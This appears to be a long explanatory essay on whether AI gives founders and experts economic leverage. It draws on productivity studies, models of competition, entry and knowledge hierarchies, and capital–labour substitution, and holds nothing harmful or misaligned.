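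Gains are much larger on some jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language in six days. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, estimated that a team of engineers would have needed about a year. Cherny has an interest in a high estimate, but even if the team would have needed only three months, the work went about fifteen times faster. A rewrite is unusually easy to check, because the new program can be compared with the old one.

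The measurements fit a gain of up to about twofold for skilled programmers in their ordinary work much better than a tenfold gain, though the newest agents may already have raised that figure. None of the studies followed a founder who also has to sell the product, answer customers and deal with the tax office.

### Whether AI can do the checking too

If AI can review its own work reliably, the limit set by a founder's reviewing time mostly goes away. Cherny told Fortune that the slowest step at Anthropic was once writing code and then became reviewing it, and that the company now gives reviews to a team of Claude instances. InfoQ reports that an automated system at Bun tries to reproduce every reported fault, and proposes a fix only after a new test fails on the old version of the program and passes on the corrected one. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a second AI model criticise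 an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Naval puts nearly all of his questions to four AI systems and compares the answers.

Amodei admits that some checks are harder to hand over to AI. AI has improved fastest at coding because a test shows immediately whether a program works, which also makes coding easy to train on. No such test exists for a good design, and a security flaw can stay hidden for years. Anthropic is training its models on these tasks, and Amodei expects any success to carry over to writing and scientific research.

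Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion, because the AI that checks may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks, and a checker catches 90% of the mistakes of the kinds it can detect. If it can detect every kind, 1% of tasks still contain a mistake after the check. If half of the mistakes are of a kind that both systems miss, 5.5% do. A second checker with the same blind spots lowers this only to about 5%, while one with no blind spots would lower it to 0.55%. Two approvals from checkers that share blind spots therefore give the founder too much confidence in the work.

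Using models from different companies should reduce shared mistakes, though models trained on much the same text will still share some. Tests like Bun's work better, because the result doesn't depend on an AI system's judgement. But they cover only what someone thought to test, so they are more useful for a known fault than for a contract, a marketing plan or a decision about what to build.

Responsibility is also hard to delegate. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University who studies trust in AI, told Confino that most founders won't hand over tasks where a mistake could be disastrous, such as analysing a contract with a major client. Catalini and colleagues expect customers to pay more and more for someone who will take responsibility for the work, and some firms to sell that guarantee as a kind of insurance. A solo founder could buy such insurance, but the insurer would want to know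 who had checked the work.

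## The view that competition passes the gains to customers

On this view, a tool that everyone can buy raises everyone's output, and prices then fall until the extra profit is gone. For example, a founder who finds a way to review the work of twenty AI agents still has rivals who can buy the same agents.

Suppose a consultant writes market reports that take ten hours each and sell for $2,000. In 1,500 hours a year the consultant writes 150 reports and earns $300,000. AI then cuts the work to two hours a report.

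| | Reports a year | Price | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 150 | $2,000 | $300,000 |
| Only this consultant uses AI | 750 | $2,000 | $1.5 million |
| Everyone uses AI | 750 | $400 | $300,000 |
| Everyone except this consultant uses AI | 150 | $400 | $60,000 |

The price settles at $400 because any higher price would pay more than $200 an hour, and another consultant would undercut it. Customers save $1,600 on every report, and the consultant earns the same as before. The multiplier in the income formula is still 5, but the lower price cuts the value of what the consultant could produce without AI from $300,000 to $60,000. The consultant now needs AI to keep earning $300,000.

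The example leaves out the cost of the AI and assumes that customers want five times as many reports at the lower price. If they don't, some consultants will have to find other work.

### Free entry

Software firms face the same pressure from new entrants. If a market yields $5 million in gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers), firms enter as long as they expect to recover the cost of building and launching a product.

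| Cost of entry | Firms that can break even | Gross profit per firm | Total spent on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 10 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| $50,000 | 100 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| $5,000 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 million |

If AI cuts the cost of entry from $500,000 to $5,000, the market has room for a thousand firms instead of ten, and the average firm still makes no profit after entry costs. Customers gain less than the drop in entry cost suggests, because the firms together still spend $5 million on entry. The savings go into building 990 more products, many of them near copies. Customers do better if the newcomers also cut prices. If price cuts shrink the firms' combined gross profit from $5 million to $1 million, only 200 firms can survive, and customers keep the other $4 million.

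Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, turns this into a formula:

number of firms = p·A/k − z

A is the total attention customers can give to products, p is what a firm earns from each unit of attention, k is the cost of entry, and z is the appeal of doing nothing or keeping an old product. If p·A is $5 million and z is 2, the market supports 8 firms when entry costs $500,000 and 998 when it costs $5,000. A bigger market doesn't help the average founder either, because doubling A roughly doubles the number of firms and leaves each one's gross profit equal to k.

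Averages hide how unequal the results are. According to a figure Catovic cites, the top 1% of publishers with any revenue in the US App Store take about 94% of all revenue. If a thousand firms split the $5 million the same way, ten would get $470,000 each and the other 990 would get about $300 each, losing nearly all of their $5,000.

The hundredfold fall in the cost of entry is the weakest assumption, because programming is only part of that cost. If $300,000 of the original $500,000 went on programming and $200,000 on finding the first customers, even free programming would leave room for only 25 firms. The measured effects on finished products are also modest. MIT Sloan, summarising research on developers who use AI tools, reports up to 180% more coding activity but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

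### Naval's change of emphasis

In 2019, Naval said that the new generation's fortunes were "all made through code or media". In *A Return to Code*, a conversation published in April, Naval (2026) said that "pure software is uninvestable", meaning companies whose only advantage is building software that other people don't know how to build. He argued that other people can now build a rough version themselves, and that within a year or less AI agents will probably build well-designed software that can serve large numbers of users. He thinks venture investors should look instead for hardware, AI models and network effects, the advantage that a messaging service gains with each new user.

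Two months earlier, Naval had predicted that the software market would have one or two giant app stores and a few huge apps at the top, and many tiny apps serving every niche at the bottom. He expected companies of 5, 10 or 20 people that serve one business niche to "get blown apart", because customers can now build the product themselves or the leading app can absorb it. He compared these companies with the bookshops that lost out to Amazon and the medium-sized television stations that lost out to YouTube.

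Naval still calls this "a renaissance for individual software creators", and the two opinions are compatible. A niche app that makes $50,000 a year is a good result for someone who built it in the evenings, but too small for a venture fund, which needs a few of its companies to become enormous to make up for the failures. He also expects the share of people who build apps to rise from about 0.1% to between 1% and 3%, which would give each creator ten to thirty times as many possible rivals.

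His voice and video messenger, Airchat, took eight or nine engineers nine to twelve months to build, which at $200,000 a year each would have cost between $1.2 million and $1.8 million. It "didn't quite work", and he sold it. He is now rebuilding it with AI agents instead of the team. That removes most of the engineering cost, but a messenger is still worth little to people whose friends don't use it.

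### How much innovators usually keep

Competition passed most of the gains from earlier technologies to customers as well. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that they captured about 7% at first, and that their profits then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up. At that rate, their share falls below 1% within ten years, while customers go on benefiting. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

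At 2.2%, the makers of an innovation worth $10 billion to society would still receive $220 million. The estimate is an average for the whole economy, so a few firms could keep far more, and the period it covers ends before smartphones and most of today's large software companies. It is good evidence against assuming that whoever creates value with AI will keep it, but weak evidence about what a particular founder will earn.

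### What rivals can't copy

In a 1986 paper, the business scholar David Teece explained why inventors often lose out to imitators. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, gives the example of EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. EMI launched the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Royal Crown was the first company to sell cola in a can and the first to sell diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately.

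Teece argues that a product needs complementary assets, such as marketing, manufacturing and after-sales support, before it makes money. Patents or secrecy can give the inventor time to acquire these assets, but if the product is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever already has them. The assets must also be hard to get. General-purpose equipment gives a firm no advantage because any firm can rent it, and a subscription to an AI model is equipment of this kind.

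Distribution is the clearest case in software. A company with 50,000 business customers can copy a small rival's best feature and offer it to all of them the next day, while the rival still has fewer than a hundred. Reputation matters most where mistakes are serious, since a hospital wants a supplier that will still support its product in five years. Some products also need a regulator's licence, years of data that no one else has, or a physical device, and faster programming does little to speed up getting any of these. Network effects protected WhatsApp even though its features were fairly easy to copy.

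An asset that protects a firm doesn't necessarily benefit its customers. A good support team benefits them, but a licence that keeps out equally competent rivals mainly lets the holder charge more.

These protections can also fail suddenly. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, had a strong reputation and a large network of users. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) found that new questions there fell from a peak of 207,000 a month in 2014 to 986 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI isn't the only cause. But the network is worth much less once programmers can get answers without it.

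### Early users and best products

Defenders of AI as leverage have two good replies. The first is that prices take time to fall. In the market reports example, the only consultant with AI makes an extra $1.2 million a year until others get it. Naval thinks early adopters have a huge edge because most people still don't use AI or don't use the newest models. He accepts that the edge wears off. A trading program makes money until everyone else has one, he says, and after that the remaining gains go to the person with better ideas.

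How long a head start lasts depends on how fast others can copy. The Craft suite suggests that copying a program's visible features now takes days, but matching its reliability takes longer. Malo and colleagues describe this open-source project to recreate 12 professional programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. It created all 12 applications between 30 September and 7 October 2026 and had 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days in public, much of it written with AI. But the median rating in the project's own roadmaps is 50% ready for real work.

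The other reply is that the best product may take most of the market, as the superstar effect implies. Naval thinks the better app wins "essentially a hundred percent". But the accounting program that was 10% better than its rival won every customer and could charge only about $2 a month, the difference in value between the two. Cheap entry can shrink that difference by bringing in more firms. Suppose each firm's program is worth a random amount between $0 and $22 a month to customers. With ten firms, the best program beats the second-best by $2 on average, which brings in $240,000 a year from 10,000 customers. With a thousand firms, the gap is about 2 cents, and the winner brings in about $2,600 a year.

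The gap shrinks because quality in this example has an upper limit, and with a thousand attempts the best ones all come close to it. If a few products are many times better than the rest, the winner can stay far ahead however many firms enter. Naval believes this, since he thinks some programmers are a hundred or a thousand times as productive as others. Such large differences in quality are more plausible for games than for accounting programs, where tax rules limit how good the product can be.

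### Crowded app stores and steady software spending

The crowding is clear in Apple's App Store. The number of new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported in Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect*. It then rose by 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000, and in the first quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year before. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* puts the first half of 2026 at almost 560,000. Such numbers have a precedent, since Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), which uses a different count, reports more than a million new apps in 2016.

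Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that new apps doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads rose by 2%. If new apps kept the same share of all downloads, the average new app got about half as many as a year earlier. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, likewise found moderately more new apps across four large marketplaces and no increase in total use. These findings fit Catovic's model well, but they don't show that customers pay less, because an app store can fill up with apps nobody wants while the popular ones keep their prices.

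Figures on business spending show no move away from bought software. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. Those figures value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they wouldn't rise if a team built twice as much for the same salaries. They also end in 2025, and Naval dates the big improvement in coding agents to December of that year. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, which Malo and colleagues also cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the product with coding agents. The survey didn't establish how much money was involved or whether the homemade versions worked.

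Customers can also gain without building anything. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a year for a program. Over three years, its own version would cost $15,000 to build and check, $8,000 a year to run and maintain, and $9,000 in likely losses from failures. That comes to $48,000, or $16,000 a year, so the supplier can't charge much more than that plus whatever the customer will pay for convenience. The customer saves up to $4,000 a year because it could leave, without cancelling anything, so prices and profit margins are a better test of this view than the number of apps or cancellations.

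Free alternatives put a similar limit on prices. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products and found up to 575 open-source projects that do similar work, a third of them created after February 2025. Most pose little threat so far. AppFlowy, which imitates the note-taking program Notion, has 2.4% as many installations through Homebrew, a tool programmers use to install software. Bruno has 54% as many as Postman, a paid tool for testing connections between programs, but Postman's installations have more than doubled since 2019.

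Customers may lose in the long run if competition removes the income that paid for the work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models this for free software, whose maintainers often earn their living from users who notice their code and later offer them paid work. When an AI agent picks and installs the code, those users may never learn who wrote it. In the model, software becomes cheaper to build, but maintainers' returns can fall even faster, in which case fewer of them share their work and everyone ends up worse off. The result assumes that maintainers keep earning their living this way, and it might not hold if AI companies paid them for the code their agents use.

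## Whether AI adds more to the output of experts or of beginners

Rivals who all buy the same AI can still differ in how much they gain from it. AI may narrow the gap between beginners and experts by giving beginners methods that experts took years to learn. Or it may widen the gap, because people with good judgement can use AI on far more work, while people with poor judgement can act on far more bad ideas. If AI narrows the gap, ordinary founders can compete with brilliant ones, but nobody can charge much for being good. If it widens the gap, superstar incomes could spread to jobs where skill used to make less difference.

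### Early experiments with chatbots

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave two writing tasks to 453 marketers, consultants, managers and other college-educated professionals (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). A typical task, such as writing a press release or a delicate email, took 20 to 30 minutes. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) for the second task. They finished it 40% faster than the others, and experienced people in the same occupations, who didn't know who had used AI, gave their work 18% higher grades.

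Among people without ChatGPT, those who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41. With ChatGPT, the correlation fell to 0.14. Participants with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those with high grades saw no change in their grades. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

The gap narrowed largely because most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with light edits or none. Their grades were no higher than those of the unedited text. An employer has little reason to pay a good writer more for submitting the same text as a poor one. But Noy and Zhang chose short tasks that required no knowledge of a particular company and little factual accuracy, and they expected human skill to matter more in real jobs.

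Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support staff who received an AI assistant at work that had learned from the conversations of successful colleagues. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that staff in this study resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners and weaker staff gained about 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the quality of the most experienced employees' work sometimes fell, and the same person gained more on rare problems than on common ones.

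The AI assistant did the job of the expert in a knowledge hierarchy, who answers the questions that workers can't. Workers also retained some of the expertise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that during outages, staff who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they had it.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, also found that AI helped weaker performers more. On 18 realistic tasks, consultants using GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Compared with their own earlier scores, consultants below the average improved by 43% and those above it by 17%. If the better group had started 50% ahead, it would have ended 23% ahead. Some of the difference could be luck, because people who do unusually badly on one test tend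 to do better on the next, with or without AI.

The researchers gave other consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 couldn't do it well. *Navigating the jagged technological frontier* reports that consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The task seemed no harder than the others, so the consultants had to judge for themselves when to ignore the AI.

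### The Kenyan trial

People in those experiments were told what to produce, whereas business owners have to decide for themselves. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI advice on 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as restaurants, poultry farms and computer shops. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Half of the owners could ask a GPT-4 mentor questions through WhatsApp, and each reply contained three to five pieces of practical advice. The others received standard business guides, which earlier research suggests people rarely read.

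The researchers asked owners about revenue and profit four times over the next two months. On average, the mentor made no measurable difference. But owners whose businesses had been below the median did nearly 10% worse than similar owners with the guides, and those above the median did about 15% better. The loss among weaker owners and the difference between the two groups are unlikely to be due to chance. The gain among stronger owners is less certain because its margin of error just includes zero.

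*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* concludes that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. This published version dropped the 2024 draft's suggestion that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. Weaker owners more often followed generic advice such as cutting prices or advertising more, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches. Stronger owners picked advice that fitted their circumstances. Examples in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) include a better detergent for a car wash and another source of power during blackouts.

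A generic suggestion, such as a price cut, could do harm. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20 on each sale. If it cuts the price to 90, it makes 10 and has to sell twice as many to earn the same. The mentor could suggest a price cut to every shop, but only an owner who knew the margin and the customers could tell whether it would work.

The researchers assigned the AI mentor at random, but the owners chose which advice to follow, so the result is more certain than the explanation for it. A newer AI system that could read a shop's accounts might warn against the price cut, which would help weaker owners most.

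### Newer models and agents

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker users when it supplied expertise the weaker ones lacked, or handled tasks it was reliably good at. It widened the gap or did harm when users had to decide which of its output to accept.

Recent experiments with AI that gives advice or answers mostly fit this account. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, AI reduced the productivity gap between more and less educated people but didn't close it, partly because the better educated used AI somewhat more effectively. Less educated participants who had used AI also did modestly better on a later task without it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that some of the best performers did worse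 with AI.

Skill at using AI may be partly separate from other skills. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without a chatbot. The ability to question the AI, filter its answers and check them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this ability gained little or did worse. Outcomes varied less when the researchers also gave participants maps of the main concepts, so training or a standard way of working could spread the gains more evenly.

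Programmers are the best-documented users of AI agents. Junior developers gained most from earlier tools that only suggested code, while MIT Sloan puts the gains for more senior developers at 8% to 13%. Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when the coding tool Cursor made its agent the default. Schulz's summary on Cursor's own website, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, reports that companies merged 39% more code changes and that experienced developers seemed more proficient with the agent. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, the reverse of the pattern for earlier tools. Acceptance is only a rough measure of how much developers get done.

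By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that across three generations of coding tools, including agents, less active developers increased their coding activity by a larger percentage than more active ones. But less active developers aren't necessarily beginners, and a larger percentage increase can be a smaller absolute increase. Someone who goes from one release a year to two doubles their output but adds fewer releases than someone who goes from 20 to 25.

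*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), the largest study of agents, covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent took per instruction | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per instruction | 600 | 3,200 |
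| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% |

Across all sessions, novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, while every group from intermediate upwards did so 28% to 33% of the time. Basic competence therefore mattered much more than mastery. Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow. An agent helps this accountant more than it helps any programmer, since the accountant alone would have produced no script.

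Coding agents therefore seem to narrow the gap between people who can and can't program, while a gap remains between those who understand the problem and those who don't. The study doesn't show that experts gain more from the agent, because it has no sessions without AI, and experts would have done better anyway. The model also rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went badly might have made its user look like a novice.

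### Why autonomy changes who gains

Ide and Talamàs explain why AI that gives advice and AI that works on its own might help different people. In their model, as in any knowledge hierarchy, workers try problems and pass the ones they can't solve to someone more knowledgeable. Firms can also rent computing power to run any number of AI agents, all with the same knowledge. Non-autonomous AI can only answer questions, while autonomous AI can also take on problems itself.

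Suppose each worker takes on one problem a year, and a solved problem is worth $100,000 and an unsolved one nothing. Answering a question takes an adviser half a year. People's knowledge is spread evenly, from those who can solve no problems alone to those who can solve all of them. Without AI, people who can solve less than about 76% of problems become workers, and the rest become advisers. Solving the model for the two levels of AI that Ide and Talamàs use in their diagrams gives the following yearly incomes.

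| | Person who solves nothing alone | Person who solves 90% | Person who solves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $36,000 | $114,000 | $158,000 |
| AI solves 42.5%, only advises | $43,000 | $109,000 | $156,000 |
| AI solves 85%, only advises | $85,000 | $94,000 | $124,000 |
| AI solves 42.5%, autonomous | $27,000 | $165,000 | $200,000 |
| AI solves 85%, autonomous | $43,000 | $103,000 | $200,000 |

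In the model, non-autonomous AI, which can only advise people, helps the least knowledgeable most because its advice is free. The model assumes more computing power than people can use, and this kind of AI has no other use, so competition drives its price to zero. Someone who can't solve any problems alone can use an AI that solves 85% of them, produce $85,000 on average and keep all of it. The best experts lose because fewer people need their advice.

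An autonomous AI agent that solves 42.5% of problems can earn $42,500 a year working alone, so nobody can rent one for less. But the best expert can direct about 3.5 of these agents and solve every problem they can't. The team produces $348,000, the agents cost $148,000 and the expert keeps $200,000. The least knowledgeable workers earn less because their advisers leave to direct AI. Their adviser could solve 76% of problems before AI, and the replacement can solve only 53%. After paying for half a year of the adviser's time, they keep $27,000 instead of $36,000. Ide and Talamàs see a hint of this in investment banking, where junior analysts have grown more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that juniors used to do.

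Autonomous AI is "basic" here if it knows about as much as pre-AI workers, and "advanced" if it knows as much as pre-AI advisers. In the example, the dividing line is 76%. Basic AI pushes people out of routine work and into advising, because cheap AI workers need advisers. Advanced AI pushes the weaker advisers into routine work. It also helps the least knowledgeable people, who can now produce $85,000 with its advice and pay $42,500 for its time.

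With advanced AI, the best expert can direct 13 agents instead of 3.5, yet earns the same $200,000, because each agent costs twice as much to rent and brings in less after rent. The expert's multiplier nearly quadruples, but the share of output the expert keeps falls from 57% to 15%. Someone who solves 90% of problems gains a lot from basic AI, then loses slightly more than that gain when AI improves enough to solve 85%.

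Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with non-autonomous AI because computers that aren't needed for advice can work on problems by themselves instead of sitting idle. Some of the extra output, however, goes to the owners of the computers.

The model fits the evidence fairly well. In the early experiments, AI advised people or drafted for them, and weaker workers gained most. *AI and jobs* describes a telemarketing experiment in which AI found promising customers by itself and passed them to 40 human sales staff. The better salespeople sold more, while the weaker ones slowed down because the customers who reached them were harder to serve.

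### What the model assumes

In this model, a question gets either a correct solution or none, so asking for advice never does harm. The Kenyan mentor could only advise, and the weakest owners did worse with it, although the model implies that they should have gained the most. The prediction about non-autonomous AI therefore holds only where people can recognise bad advice or the advice is reliably good.

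Ide and Talamàs also assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. This keeps the rent of an AI agent down to what it could earn alone, so the expert gets the rest of the gain. If computing power were scarce, its owners could charge more and take the gain themselves. If there were more computers than worthwhile problems, everyone who knows less than the AI would become unemployed.

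In the model, people's knowledge is fixed, so expertise stays equally scarce. The call-centre outages suggest that AI can teach, which would make expertise more common and less valuable. But *Verified, not generated* cites an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 could get answers without working through the problems, and learned less. If beginners also lose the junior jobs in which they used to learn, experts could become scarcer.

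### When people and AI know different things

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that knowledge has only one dimension, so an expert can do everything a less knowledgeable person or AI can do. The accountant understands the reconciliation rules better than the AI but can't write Python. Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, therefore give people and AI two kinds of knowledge, with AI ahead in one and behind in the other. AI tries every problem first and passes its failures to a person, whose pay depends on how many of those they can solve:

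pay = problems only the person can solve / all problems the AI fails to solve

In a set of 200 problems, with proportions from their own example, the person and the AI can both solve 20, only the AI can solve 60, only the person can solve 40, and neither can solve 80. Working alone, the person would solve 60 of the 200, or 30%. If the person works only on the 120 problems the AI fails on, they solve 40, or 33%. They get more done in the same time because the AI has removed many problems that they would have failed on.

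Now suppose the AI improves where people used to be ahead. It learns to solve 19 of the 40 problems that only the person could solve, and 42 of the 80 that neither could. It still fails on 59, and the person can solve 21 of those, or 36%, up from 33%. Pay rises although far fewer problems need a person, because the person spends a smaller share of their time on problems they can't solve. If the AI had instead learned to solve 21 of the 40 and 38 of the 80, it would have failed on 61. The person could have solved 19 of those, or 31%, so pay would have fallen.

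This changes if the person and the AI can fully combine what they know on the same problem. The person can then finish what the AI started, so every problem the AI learns to solve alone is one that the two would have solved together. Progress in the AI's weak area then always lowers pay, while progress in its strong area raises pay whether or not they can combine their knowledge. The effect on pay therefore depends partly on how easily people can build on an AI's unfinished work. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Ide and Talamàs quote, said in March 2026 that AI tools had been very bad at producing partial progress.

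Researchers often measure what people contribute by comparing AI alone with people using AI, but a shrinking gap between the two doesn't prove that human work is losing value. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 AI models. The gap was smaller for larger models, which did better alone but helped people do only about as well as smaller models did. In the example where pay rises, the person's contribution also shrinks, from 20% of all problems to 10.5%.

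*The Turing Valley* assumes that everyone has the same knowledge, so it doesn't compare experts with beginners directly. But it suggests that what people know can matter as much as how much they know. Ide and Talamàs argue that when people can't easily build on an AI's work, they can still benefit from learning things the AI already does better, because they have to solve the whole of any problem it passes on to them.

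### If AI surpasses the best experts

In the original model, the very best person does extremely well as long as AI falls slightly short of them. With an AI that solves 99% of problems, someone who solves everything could direct 200 agents. But fewer people direct agents as AI improves. In the example, the top 30% of people do so when the AI solves 42.5% of problems, and only the top 5% do when it solves 85%.

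Once AI can solve every problem, no one needs to advise it, but people can still take on problems and ask the AI when they get stuck. With the same numbers as before, someone who solves nothing alone would earn $50,000, someone who solves 90% would earn $95,000, and the best expert would earn $100,000. The best expert would earn twice as much as the least knowledgeable person, down from 4.4 times as much. AI would narrow the gap mainly by making expertise less valuable, and the best expert would be worse off than before AI existed.

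*The Turing Valley* reaches a similar conclusion. When people can no longer solve any problem the AI fails to solve, even with its help, they earn nothing for handling its failures and would do better to work on their own.

Even the $50,000 depends on there always being more worthwhile problems than people and machines to work on them. If machines could take on all of them, everyone who knows less than the AI would be out of work in the model, and by then the AI would know more than anyone. People could still earn money in ways the model leaves out, such as taking legal responsibility for the AI's work or owning the computers it runs on.

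## The view that AI favours owners of capital and large firms

Computers earn money for their owners whether or not the owners know anything about the work. Until now, someone with money who wanted to produce more also had to find people to hire. If AI can do what employees do, that person needs only money. This would weaken the position of employees and of founders, most of whom start with more skill than money.

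In Rosen's hierarchy, a good decision at the top is worth more in a larger firm. If an AI manager decides as well as the founder, the founder's decisions no longer add this value. The founder can still do a job, but it adds only one person's work, say $100,000 a year, whatever the firm's size. That is 10% of output in a firm that produces $1 million a year and 0.1% in one that produces $100 million.

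L Rudolf L argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that AI that replaces labour gives society less reason to care about people and makes those who already hold power harder to dislodge. L Rudolf L uses "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software as well as money. L Rudolf L also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do, to make it harder to change the world by starting a company.

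### How easily capital replaces people

Economists usually analyse this with a production function that combines capital K and labour L into output Y:

Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here a sets how much capital matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about σ% more machines per worker. When K and L earn what they add to output, the formula implies

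capital income / labour income = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive and capital's share rises towards 100% of income as machines accumulate. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and labour's share grows instead. At exactly 1, the shares don't change. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold.

| σ | Output per worker | Wage | Capital's share |
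|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high | 0.7% |
| 1 | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high | 40% |
| 2 | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 87% |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 41 times as high | unchanged | 98.5% |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, nearly all income goes to capital, yet wages still more than quadruple, so a falling labour share doesn't necessarily mean falling pay. Wages fail to rise only when machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

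Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare capital and labour to hammers and hands. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so extra hammers make hands more valuable. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital raised wages and lowered its own return, but will be right once robots and AI can produce things without human labour.

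### A race between automation and machines

A single σ for the whole economy doesn't show how the economy might move from the top row to the bottom one. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, split all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they need. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount, and that amount rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so the ones machines can't do limit how much the others can add to output.

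People stay scarce as long as machines' share of the available work is larger than the share of tasks machines can do. If there is machinery equivalent to nine workers for every person, machines supply 90% of the available work, and people stay scarce until machines can do 90% of the tasks. The next table assumes that a person without machines produces $20,000 a year, that a unit of machinery does as much as a person on any task it can do, and that σ between tasks is 0.5.

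| Tasks machines can do | Machinery per person | Output per person | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 workers' worth | $180,000 | $65,000 |
| 95% | 9 workers' worth | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 95% | 39 workers' worth | $780,000 | $76,000 |
| 100% | 39 workers' worth | $800,000 | $20,000 |

In the second row, there are too few machines to do all the automated tasks. The tasks left to people take only half of their time, so in the other half they compete with machines, and every wage falls to what a machine earns. In the third row there are enough machines again and wages recover. But labour's share of income is about 10%, down from 36% in the first row, so the share can fall far even though σ between tasks is below 1. In the last row people have no tasks of their own, and more machines won't raise their pay.

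Korinek and Suh conclude that wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If the human brain limits how complex tasks can be, machines eventually master them all and wages collapse. In their simulations with AGI in five or twenty years, the economy grows around ten times as fast as usual, and wages collapse as AGI approaches. They also find that automation could raise pay for a shrinking group of superstars while most people's skills lose value, so leverage might grow for a few people shortly before it disappears.

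Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar destination but is more hopeful about pay. After AGI, a worker is worth at most the computing power, or compute, that would do the same job. If machines can do all the work, total output becomes

Y = A × (compute + people's work measured in compute)

where A is what one unit of compute produces. Earlier in economic history, people's skill multiplied what machines could do. Here the two are simply added together, so building more computers doesn't make anyone's work more valuable. Labour's share heads towards zero because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't.

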